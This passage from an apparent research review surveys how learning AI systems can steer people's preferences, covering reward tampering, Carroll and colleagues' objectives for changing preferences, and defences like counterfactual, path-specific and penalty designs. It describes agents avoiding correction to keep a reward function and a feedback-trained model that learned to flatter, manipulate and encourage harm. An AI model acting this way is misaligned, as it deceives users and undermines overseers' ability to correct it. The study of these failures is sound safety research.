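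A learner could do the same with preferences. If its rule is to adopt whatever view a person ends up with, it can lead them to a convenient view and then record that view correctly. Armstrong's 2015 paper lists ways an advanced agent with a good model of people might do this. It could choose whom to ask, ask some questions when people are tired, or ask leading questions. If it has to generalise from simple examples, it could choose the examples. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards someone than to pushing someone in front of it, so asking about one case would support a different general rule from asking about the other. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or seize the channel through which their answers arrive.

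Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call a closely related problem feedback tampering. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent meant to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds gets more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. By their definition, an agent tampers if it disrupts the conditions under which its designers expected the reward function to match the intended one. This definition requires an intended reward function, but we can ask whether a process is riggable even if there is no fact about what the person wants.

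### The reward that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it has nothing to gain by interfering, because the note already exists. If they tell it to maximise one that someone will write in an hour, it can write the note itself. Designers can prevent this by telling it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written then if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

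In general, designers pick a default policy π₀, such as remaining switched off, and define the map from environments to reward functions by

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

For each way the world might be, the counterfactual method uses the reward function that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed the default policy. The formula does not include the agent's real actions. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent always followed her answer.

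The repair has three drawbacks. Nobody can observe what a person would have written if the agent had stayed off, so the agent has to estimate it. Designers must also define the process precisely. As Armstrong and colleagues note, an agent that learns by "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent", and connecting such words to the world is itself an unsolved problem. Finally, the counterfactual person never benefits from anything the agent finds out. If the agent discovers that banks are about to stop hiring and tells the mother, her change of mind won't count, even though most people would welcome that kind of influence.

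Armstrong's 2015 paper proposed a different repair, which compensates the agent for any change in its values so that it neither gains nor loses. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O’Rourke, 2017) treats this as one of a wider class of methods. An agent compensated this way doesn't resist correction, but it has no reason to protect the mechanism that corrects it, and it will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

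### When the facts do not supply the map

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed map from facts to preferences. Where the facts settle what a person wants, designers can reasonably hope to find the right map. When both parents would say doctor, the map should clearly give R_D. The ordinary agent went wrong only because its rule left its reward function at an even mixture until it asked. A rule that used the information the agent already had would have solved the problem. As with Alice's assistant, the problem did not depend on unsettled preferences.

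The difficulty is greater when the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother was right, and the figure of 2.45 depends on that choice. If they had chosen the father, the agent that visits him would have earned its full 5.2, while the agent that follows the mother would have earned 2.25 on average instead of 5.0. The experiment shows that one agent follows the stipulated parent and the other does not, but it can't show which parent to stipulate.

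Nadia is like the child whose parents disagree. She would favour chatbots of the dead if she heard about the widow first and oppose them if she heard about the dead man first. A learner that can predict this, and adopts whichever view she ends up with, can choose her view by choosing which story she hears first. To prevent this, its designers could have it use the view she would form if she heard the widow's story first, the view she would form if she heard the dead man's first, or an even mixture of the two. Each of these rules makes the process uninfluenceable, so the learner can't pick the answer. But a rule that ignored Nadia and rewarded the system for collecting stamps would also do this, so making the process uninfluenceable doesn't ensure that the designers' answer is correct.

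The map η contains all of the learner's normative assumptions, which *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* calls "bridging assumptions". In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong says that he found some of the problems with value-learning algorithms because he focused on the procedure and treated the true reward function as non-existent. This makes sense, since anyone who assumes that a true reward function exists may also assume that the agent's actions can't affect it.

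Commenters on an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, disagreed about how often the facts leave a person's preferences undetermined. One argued that people's "narrow" values, such as having a nice time at the moment, exist from the start, but that coherent "ambitious" values about the long-run future of the universe appear only after a process of reflection. A learner can't infer these ambitious values from present behaviour because they don't yet exist to cause it. Another commenter asked why anyone should care about the result of that reflection unless they valued it already, in which case the values in effect exist now. The reply was that caring about the reflection is itself a narrow value. This seems a fair answer, but it implies that the person's present values include some guidance on how to extend them.

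In the same discussion, Armstrong explained that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, whereas the result of ambitious learning depends on the details of the situation. The counterfactual repair therefore works best for firm preferences, where it is least needed. Someone who firmly wants to pay less for electricity would have written that in the envelope under almost any default policy, but what someone with no settled view on chatbots of the dead would have written depends on what happens in the imagined hour, which the designers determine when they choose the default.

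So even when people's preferences are underdetermined, designers can prevent a learner from gaining by steering people. They can stipulate an answer in advance, but then they are making the decision themselves. They will make some of these decisions badly, particularly on questions nobody has thought about yet, and will want people to be able to correct the system later. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. They do not prove this, but the reason seems clear enough. People's corrections depend on what they think at the time, and a system that works among them can affect what they think.

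Designers therefore have to choose between rules that nobody can correct and ones the system can exploit. Armstrong and colleagues hope for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change. Their definitions are all-or-nothing, so they don't distinguish a process that the agent could shift very slightly from one in which it picks its reward function. The definitions also ignore how much the agent loses by steering. If the child lost ten points instead of one for asking the mother, the process would be just as riggable, but the child would ask the father.

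## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

When one person's preferences change, designers face a choice similar to the one between two parents' answers. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. Even if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted each time, it would still have to follow her earlier preference, follow her later one, or strike some balance between them.

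In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem and compare eight ways of solving it. They assume that we know what the person would want at every moment and how each action would change it, so the difficulties they find don't come from a lack of evidence.

### A model in which rewards change

In the standard model, one reward function scores every transition from beginning to end. A dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, adds a variable θ_t for the person's cognitive state at time t. This covers anything about them that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. When the system takes action a_t, the world and the person may both change, with probability

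T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores every possible transition, including those that would happen while the person was in a different state. So when Alice wants to eat healthily, her reward function can give a low score to eating a burger later, even if her preferences will have changed by then and she would enjoy it.

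If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, designers can simply choose it. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

The model also gives influence a precise meaning. Let ξ^θ be the person's sequence of cognitive states over H steps, and π_noop the inaction policy. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

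and, as before, an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy does this. The definition is broad enough to cover side effects. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an "incentive" to influence someone if random behaviour happened to change them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views. His scores depend on which views he holds.

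| | Showing Bob conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By his original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Bob originally wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he becomes one he wants always to see it, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

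One natural objective is real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

U_RT = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, since users click according to what they want at the time. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, or 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, with 20 against 0. Over three, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher, with 100 against 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he starts out strongly opposed.

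Under real-time reward, the original Bob and the converted Bob could keep changing their scores to override each other, with no natural stopping point. A defender of real-time reward could reply that the original scores must be wrong, because if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first exposure a much lower score. Over ten steps, anything below −800 would protect him. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob would have to lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

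The bidding matters because the objective adds the scores of two different Bobs as if they were on the same scale. In another example from the paper, a person's original preferences give 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. After being influenced, they would give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The system therefore influences the person to get the higher scores, even though they clearly prefer inaction, by 5 points, both before and after. Subtracting 20 from both of the later scores would remove this incentive without changing any of their preferences. Someone who thinks the numbers measure happiness might accept the result, but the system would then be serving the person's happiness at the expense of their preferences.

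Another suggestion is to treat Bob's outlook as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function can cover everything. This doesn't seem to settle which of Bob's preferences the AI should serve, because designers must still decide how the function scores showing the original Bob a conspiracy theory. If it uses his view at the time, it is the same as real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen an objective for the dynamic model, they can always rewrite it as an ordinary model with one reward function, provided that the state includes the full history, but this doesn't help them choose the objective.

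The paper has another story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100, even for days when she is tired, and being left alone at −100. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences over the ones the system produced, but Diana's energised preferences over her original, tired ones. If they are right, no general rule that depends only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases, because it has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

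One could instead say that the trainer should leave Diana alone, since nudging her against her present wishes may be paternalistic. The rule that original preferences count would then fit at least this pair of cases.

### Serving the original preferences

This rule gives the initial-reward objective, Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Designers come close to using this objective when they learn someone's reward function and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions. Since later preferences don't affect the score, the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

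The objective protects the original Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first encounters him, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because a user whose habits have been reinforced may ask for more of the same each time.

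The paper compares the two objectives in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and doing either job makes the person like it more. Suppose the person at first enjoys only delivering plates. A robot maximising real-time reward could gain by blocking the plates until the person took up onions and came to like delivering them, since each dish offers three onion deliveries to enjoy. A robot maximising initial reward could gain by keeping the person away from onions so that they didn't develop that taste, even when carrying one would help the team. Neither robot would be serving the person very well.

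Maximising initial reward can also lead an AI to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. An assistant that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, because it still scores his life by his original ambition. Over 100 steps as a poet, his real-time reward totals −1,000, and the assistant would make the same choice if the total were −10,000.

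Derek's aversion comes with the life he asked for, so the assistant changes what he wants without trying to. The broad definition of an incentive includes such by-products. Whether the assistant was wrong to help him start is also debatable, because Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and some people would respect that. The objection is much stronger once he hates the life and the assistant still pushes him to continue.

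### Planning for longer or shorter periods

Bob was safe from a system that planned only two steps ahead, which suggests that long horizons are the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for a simple class of models. There are finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two possible cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁. They start in θ₀, and one particular action moves them to θ₁ permanently. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after that action, and r̄(π, s, θ) the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, of following policy π from s and θ. If there is a policy π and some ε > 0 such that

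r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max_{π′} r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where π′ ranges over all policies that never influence the person, then for any sufficiently large horizon H, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences them.

Under the theorem, a system that plans far enough ahead gains by changing a person if it can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original one. The loss from making the change is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar. If he rated the first exposure −1,000 instead of −100, the system would have to plan 13 steps ahead, rather than 3, before it converted him.

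This is the most general support so far for the fourth step of the argument, that a system maximising people's satisfaction gains by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. But it covers only real-time reward, and it needs a common scale for comparing a person's satisfaction before and after the change. It also doesn't apply if the original preferences are already as easy to satisfy as any others.

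Training a system over a short horizon prevents some kinds of influence, because the system can't carry out influence that takes more steps than the horizon, or learn that it increases reward. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds, as the paper's clickbait example shows. A recommender can serve ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the reward from them later. A recommender trained over too short a horizon would choose clickbait because its training doesn't count the later loss.

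Suppose a system earns a reward of 2 for showing a trusting user news and 3 for clickbait, but clickbait disillusions the user, after which everything earns 1. A system that maximizes only the next reward serves clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while three items of news earn 6. A system with exactly three steps would earn the most, 7, by serving clickbait last. The one-step system harms the user because the drop in rewards comes after its horizon ends. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

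A longer horizon can stop a system from using clickbait but also give it time to learn how to addict its users. Influence can also be the better choice at some horizons but not at longer ones. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

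It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video to maximise watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, it will, under idealised conditions, converge on the best strategy for the whole session, even though it appears to make one choice at a time.

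Recent work on chatbots mostly criticises time horizons that are too short. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that asking people which of two replies is better within a single session favours agreement and validation, even when this worsens longer-term outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes using long-run measures, such as people's loss of cognitive skills, as constraints or rewards in training. Rewarding long-run satisfaction would bring back Bob's problem. Penalising the loss of skills would avoid it, but designers would have to decide that skills matter even when a user no longer misses them.

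### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare the following objectives.

| Objective | What it maximises | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total reward, with each step scored by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Favours changing people if they then become easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Total reward, with every step scored by the person's preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system is free to produce a favourable judge |
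| Initial reward | Total reward, with every step scored by the person's preferences at the start | If later preferences don't count, there should be no reason to change them | Causes reward lock-in, and can still change people and leave them dissatisfied, as with Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | Total reward, with each step scored by the preferences the person would have had then under inaction | People should be able to develop as they would have without the system | Gives no credit for helping people develop better than they would have alone, and still makes Derek a poet |
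| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | This excludes influence completely | Excludes welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Reward at the next step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Total reward by one chosen set of preferences | If one set is correct, the system should use it | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
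| ParetoUD | No single total: it selects an efficient policy from those that every reachable reward function scores at least as high as inaction | The system should never be worse than no system by any preferences the person could have | Often permits only inaction |

A system has even more freedom under final reward than under real-time reward. In Bob's case, exposure is the best choice even with only one step, because the converted Bob gives exposure a reward of 100, while the original Bob would have given inaction 10.

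The usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons can fit two rows of the table. If each fragment of text counts as a step, the method resembles final reward, because the person judges a reply after reading all of it. If each whole reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. Either way, the system can be rewarded for flattery. Both matches are rough because they assume, among other things, that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the context. If it can't, training produces some mixture of many people's preferences at different times, which is a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

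A compromise between a person's different selves may seem fairer than choosing one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing decisions that will change them should take a weighted average of their selves' values. Suppose a system gave the original Bob 60% of the weight and the converted Bob 40%. Each exposure would score 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and each step of inaction 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The system would show Bob conspiracy theories even though his original self has more weight, because the converted Bob minds inaction far more than the original Bob enjoys it. It would choose inaction only if the original Bob had more than about 65% of the weight, and designers can't tell from Bob's preferences whether he should have that much.

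### A veto for every possible self

The last objective in the table avoids these comparisons. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≥ E_{π_noop}[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach under some policy. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another. Each reward function compares only its own scores, so designers don't need a common scale. The person who preferred inaction by 5 points both before and after would be safe. The condition extends Pettigrew's idea that a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both beforehand and afterwards.

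The objective does permit some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the objective permits both kinds of persuasion. It doesn't rank one above the other, and Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, so the system ends up deciding Taylor's career.

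Bob's case is more typical of the paper's examples. By his original preferences, each exposure scores 110 less than doing nothing, so the rule allows only inaction. It also allows only inaction for Diana's trainer and Derek's assistant.

The rule is strict because a possible self can veto an action even if the person never becomes that self. Suppose an assistant could help Bob check the sources of what he reads. He would welcome this now, but he would hate it if he were a conspiracy theorist, so the rule forbids it. The rule is also stricter for a more persuasive system, which can bring about more cognitive states and so has to satisfy more possible selves who might object.

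Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only acceptable policy, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is sensible for a recommender that can only show Bob conspiracy theories, but less so for one that helps him check his sources. Designers could deny a veto to selves that only manipulation would produce. But they would then need to know which preference changes are legitimate, and the rule was meant to work without that knowledge.

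Kanwal and Tran propose a looser limit, which they call bounded influence. It caps both the total shift in a person's preferences relative to a baseline and the shift at any one step. The baseline can vary, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. A cap would permit modest help that an absolute veto would block. But Bob's preferences and Diana's change by the same amount and at the same speed, so any cap strict enough to protect Bob also stops the trainer from helping Diana. Designers could set different caps for news and exercise, but they would then have to judge which changes are good.

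### Invented people with definite preferences

All of these failures come from constructed examples. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers they thought a learning method might plausibly produce, and they say that their labels for good and bad outcomes are their own judgements. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. An objective that leads to a bad outcome for Derek might still serve most people well.

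The results also depend on what counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If serving clickbait were the default instead, users would "naturally" become disillusioned. The constrained objective requires preferences to develop as they would under inaction, so it would then require the system to disillusion users.

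Later researchers have still had to choose which preferences count. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether AI models keep track of simulated users whose preferences change after events in their lives. After each change, it counts only the new preference as correct and marks answers based on the old one wrong. This is reasonable when someone's circumstances have changed, but the same standard would favour ordering fast food for Alice even if her assistant had talked her out of her diet. Keswani and colleagues leave the question open because they think the answer depends on why the earlier and later preferences differ.

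The assumption that preferences are definite at each moment matters most for the larger argument. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true lifelong reward function, but their model gives each cognitive state exactly one. They informally define this as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer about how a person in that state would evaluate each transition. They add that assuming full knowledge of these reward functions strengthens their conclusion, since the hard choices remain even without uncertainty. This is a good reply if the preferences exist and are merely hard to discover. But if preferences are underdetermined at each moment, the learning method's normative assumptions determine the answer, so designers have already made a choice before they consider any of the eight objectives.

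That earlier choice can determine whether a person's preferences have changed. When the cafeteria moves the cake to the back and the fruit to the front, Joe switches from cake to fruit. Under a method that assumes he wants the prominent dish, his preference stayed the same. Under a method that assumes he wants whatever he picks, his preference changed from cake to fruit. If an AI system rearranged the counter, it influenced Joe's preferences according to the second method but not the first.

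Maximising initial reward also becomes less conservative than it looks. Before her conversation, Nadia had no view on chatbots that imitate the dead, but a system maximising her initial reward needs a score for them. The system then judges everything that follows by whatever score its learning method recorded, so it may hold her to an opinion she never had.

The veto rule has a different problem in Nadia's case. She could come to favour these chatbots or to oppose them, so both versions of her are reachable. If each version would rather the assistant did nothing than act on the opposite view, they veto each other's policies, and the rule bars the assistant from following either. If both would rather have either view than none, as with Taylor's careers, the rule allows the assistant to lead her to either one.

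## Whether an incentive to manipulate can be avoided

The last step of the argument is that designers should expect manipulation. The evidence so far mostly concerns objectives, meaning which policy would score highest if a system found it. But training may not find the highest-scoring policy, and a system that learns it in training may not get to use it on the public.

If sales count towards the score, the company's objective rewards its assistant for telling Nadia about the widow first. The assistant can learn this trick in training only if it sometimes opens with the widow and sometimes with the dead man, and if the training process credits a later sale to the opening. It would not learn the trick if its developers scored only how much users liked each reply. After training, the trick still works only if people respond as the training users did and the assistant gets past the company's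 checks.

Underdetermined preferences do not create any of these conditions. A person with no settled view is probably easier to influence and less likely to complain afterwards. But the system gains nothing from a user's indecision unless it can affect her view, its horizon is long enough to include the payoff, and its feedback rewards the result. The horizon need not be very long, as the clickbait example showed.

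According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome if it can cause that outcome and the outcome in turn raises its reward. They draw such situations as diagrams, with arrows running from the agent's decisions to whatever those decisions affect, and from there to the reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the decisions through a person's preferences to the reward, the agent can't increase its reward by changing those preferences. If there is such a chain, the agent may gain by changing them, though the diagram alone doesn't show that it will. A designer who wants to remove the incentive therefore tries to remove an arrow from the chain.

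An incentive to use influence as a means is narrower than an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it in their 2024 paper, which also covers influence that is a by-product. A design can remove the narrower incentive and still have an influence incentive under their definition. Some of the disagreement about whether the incentive can be avoided comes from this difference.

### Scoring the future by the current reward function

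An old proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which Everitt and colleagues develop, is meant to stop an agent from gaining by acquiring a more generous reward function. The agent at time k scores everything it foresees by the function it has at time k:

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over all later times t,

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_k specifies the reward function in force at time k. If the function changes, the agent switches to the new one. This differs from the initial-reward objective, which keeps the first function throughout.

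Everitt and colleagues apply the proposal to their agent that can tamper with its rewards for rocks and diamonds. Its designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on its route will correct the function if the agent passes. An agent that scores the future by its current function gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards, but it may have an incentive to protect the current one. If it predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it goes around the user and keeps collecting them.

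The remedy is to make the agent plan as if its present goal will guide all its later actions, although it won't. This agent makes no detour. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided that the function scores only states of the world and is "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

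Unlike a piece of code, a person's preferences can't be private in this sense, because people act on them. Suppose Alice wants to be healthy, and her assistant scores possible futures by that wish. What she eats next month depends on what she feels like eating then, so the assistant can get a higher score by putting her off burgers. She may well be grateful, but the assistant has an incentive to change her tastes by whichever method works best, even if that means frightening her. The guarantee therefore covers the system's record of Alice's preferences, but not her actual preferences.

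### Ignoring effects that run through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address this case. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately, and they give people's political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective credits the agent only with effects that do not run through the delicate part. For each action a, the agent calculates its total reward U as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would under some default action ā:

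score(a) = U(a, Z_ā), instead of U(a, Z_a).

In their illustration, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put and keep the short way blocked, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part without trying to cause them. Similarly, Alice's assistant would calculate as if her tastes were going to develop by default, so it would gain nothing by putting her off burgers.

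To use this method, designers need a causal map of the situation and a way to observe people's preferences. They have to decide which parts of the map are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They also have to estimate how those parts would have developed by default, and beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the resulting effects without further assumptions. For someone like Nadia, the choice of default also determines which view the calculation attributes to her, as it did with the counterfactual repair.

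Even if the designers get all this right, the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many different directions.

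Their own experiment tested preferences that were not stable. It simulated recommenders serving ten types of article to ten types of user, who grew more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly, so a recommender could change its users' preferences just by making accurate recommendations.

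Farquhar and colleagues also imagine a user who, given his present outlook, would be most interested in content that would radicalise him. A recommender that ignored his future views would still serve that content, and so would radicalise him without having an instrumental goal to do so.

Underdetermined preferences make stability harder to assume. If the order of two stories can settle what Nadia thinks, an assistant with no incentive to influence her opinion will still settle it by choosing the order. The assistant's objective doesn't determine whether that counts as damage.

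### Penalising changes in preferences

Designers could respond to side effects by penalizing the system for changing users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an earlier simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users whose tastes lie near certain other directions choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect the recommendations to satisfy. The researchers used 10,000 simulated ten-step histories to train and check a neural network that predicts how tastes would develop under a new recommender.

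The researchers then scored each recommender's choices by the tastes users had at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender without the penalty maximised only the score by current tastes, while one with the penalty maximised the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
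|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by herding users towards one region of the circle, where they consumed things that were worth nothing to them by their initial tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. The penalised system also had the highest total, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. Its engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company that depends on engagement might not. The penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on the network's predictions instead of on the simulated users. This matters because, with real users, the designers would have only the predictions.

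The method assumes that designers know how preferences lead to choices and can list some changes they regard as safe. Any other change counts against the system, even if it is an improvement. With Bob's figures, showing him a conspiracy theory after his conversion would score 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving the original Bob alone would score 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 per step, so the system would leave him alone. Diana's figures are the same, so it would also leave her on the couch.

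A large enough gain can also outweigh a penalty. If the converted Bob rated each conspiracy theory at 300 instead of 100, the system would lose 300 on the first exposure and then gain 300 − 100 − 100 = 100 on each later one. Over six or more steps, this beats leaving him alone, so the system would convert him.

### Assistance games

A fourth design makes the reward depend on a fixed parameter instead of the person's changing preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world s, the human's and robot's actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start. Since θ never changes, the robot gains by learning it but cannot gain by altering it.

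In one example, a human can make two items of office supplies, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes the human is working alone can infer from two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. If it started out thinking all values of θ equally likely, it will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. But if both players understand one of each to mean that the two items are worth about the same, the human can make one of each and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to teach the robot, and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more, although neither player is rewarded for teaching itself.

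All this depends on a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects θ. The robot never observes θ, so it can't learn that model from experience, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply it. This is the familiar need for normative assumptions. If the model is correct and some further conditions hold, the robot's only incentive to influence the human's answers is to make them more informative. That is usually welcome, but they note that it could extend to forceful interrogation.

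An assistance game does not rule out manipulation either. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which an operator wants one of three things, each equally likely. If the system manipulates the operator, the operator asks for the next thing along instead. A system that models this response can infer the real preference from the request, so it loses no information by distorting the request. In this example, its best policy is to manipulate the operator and then infer the preference. If the operator in fact reports accurately even when manipulated, the system infers the wrong preference every time.

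The game cannot represent Nadia, because she has no θ to observe. Under an accurate model of her, either story could have produced her firm opinion, so the opinion would give the system no information, and it would be left with the odds its designers gave it. A system that overlooked the effect of order would treat her opinion as evidence of what she had wanted all along. It would still have swayed her, although, like any uninfluenceable learner, it would not have planned to.

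### Training on simulated approval

Developers have mostly paid people to rate chatbots' answers, but users' own ratings are free and can help tailor a model to each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what behavior training on users' ratings would produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by another language model and repeatedly retrained it on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

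The 128,000 opening situations were of four kinds. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. A third group was undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, and leaving out the drawbacks when undecided users asked for advice. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harmful behavior did not require a long horizon. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps did not make it much worse, though Williams and colleagues attributed this to unstable training.

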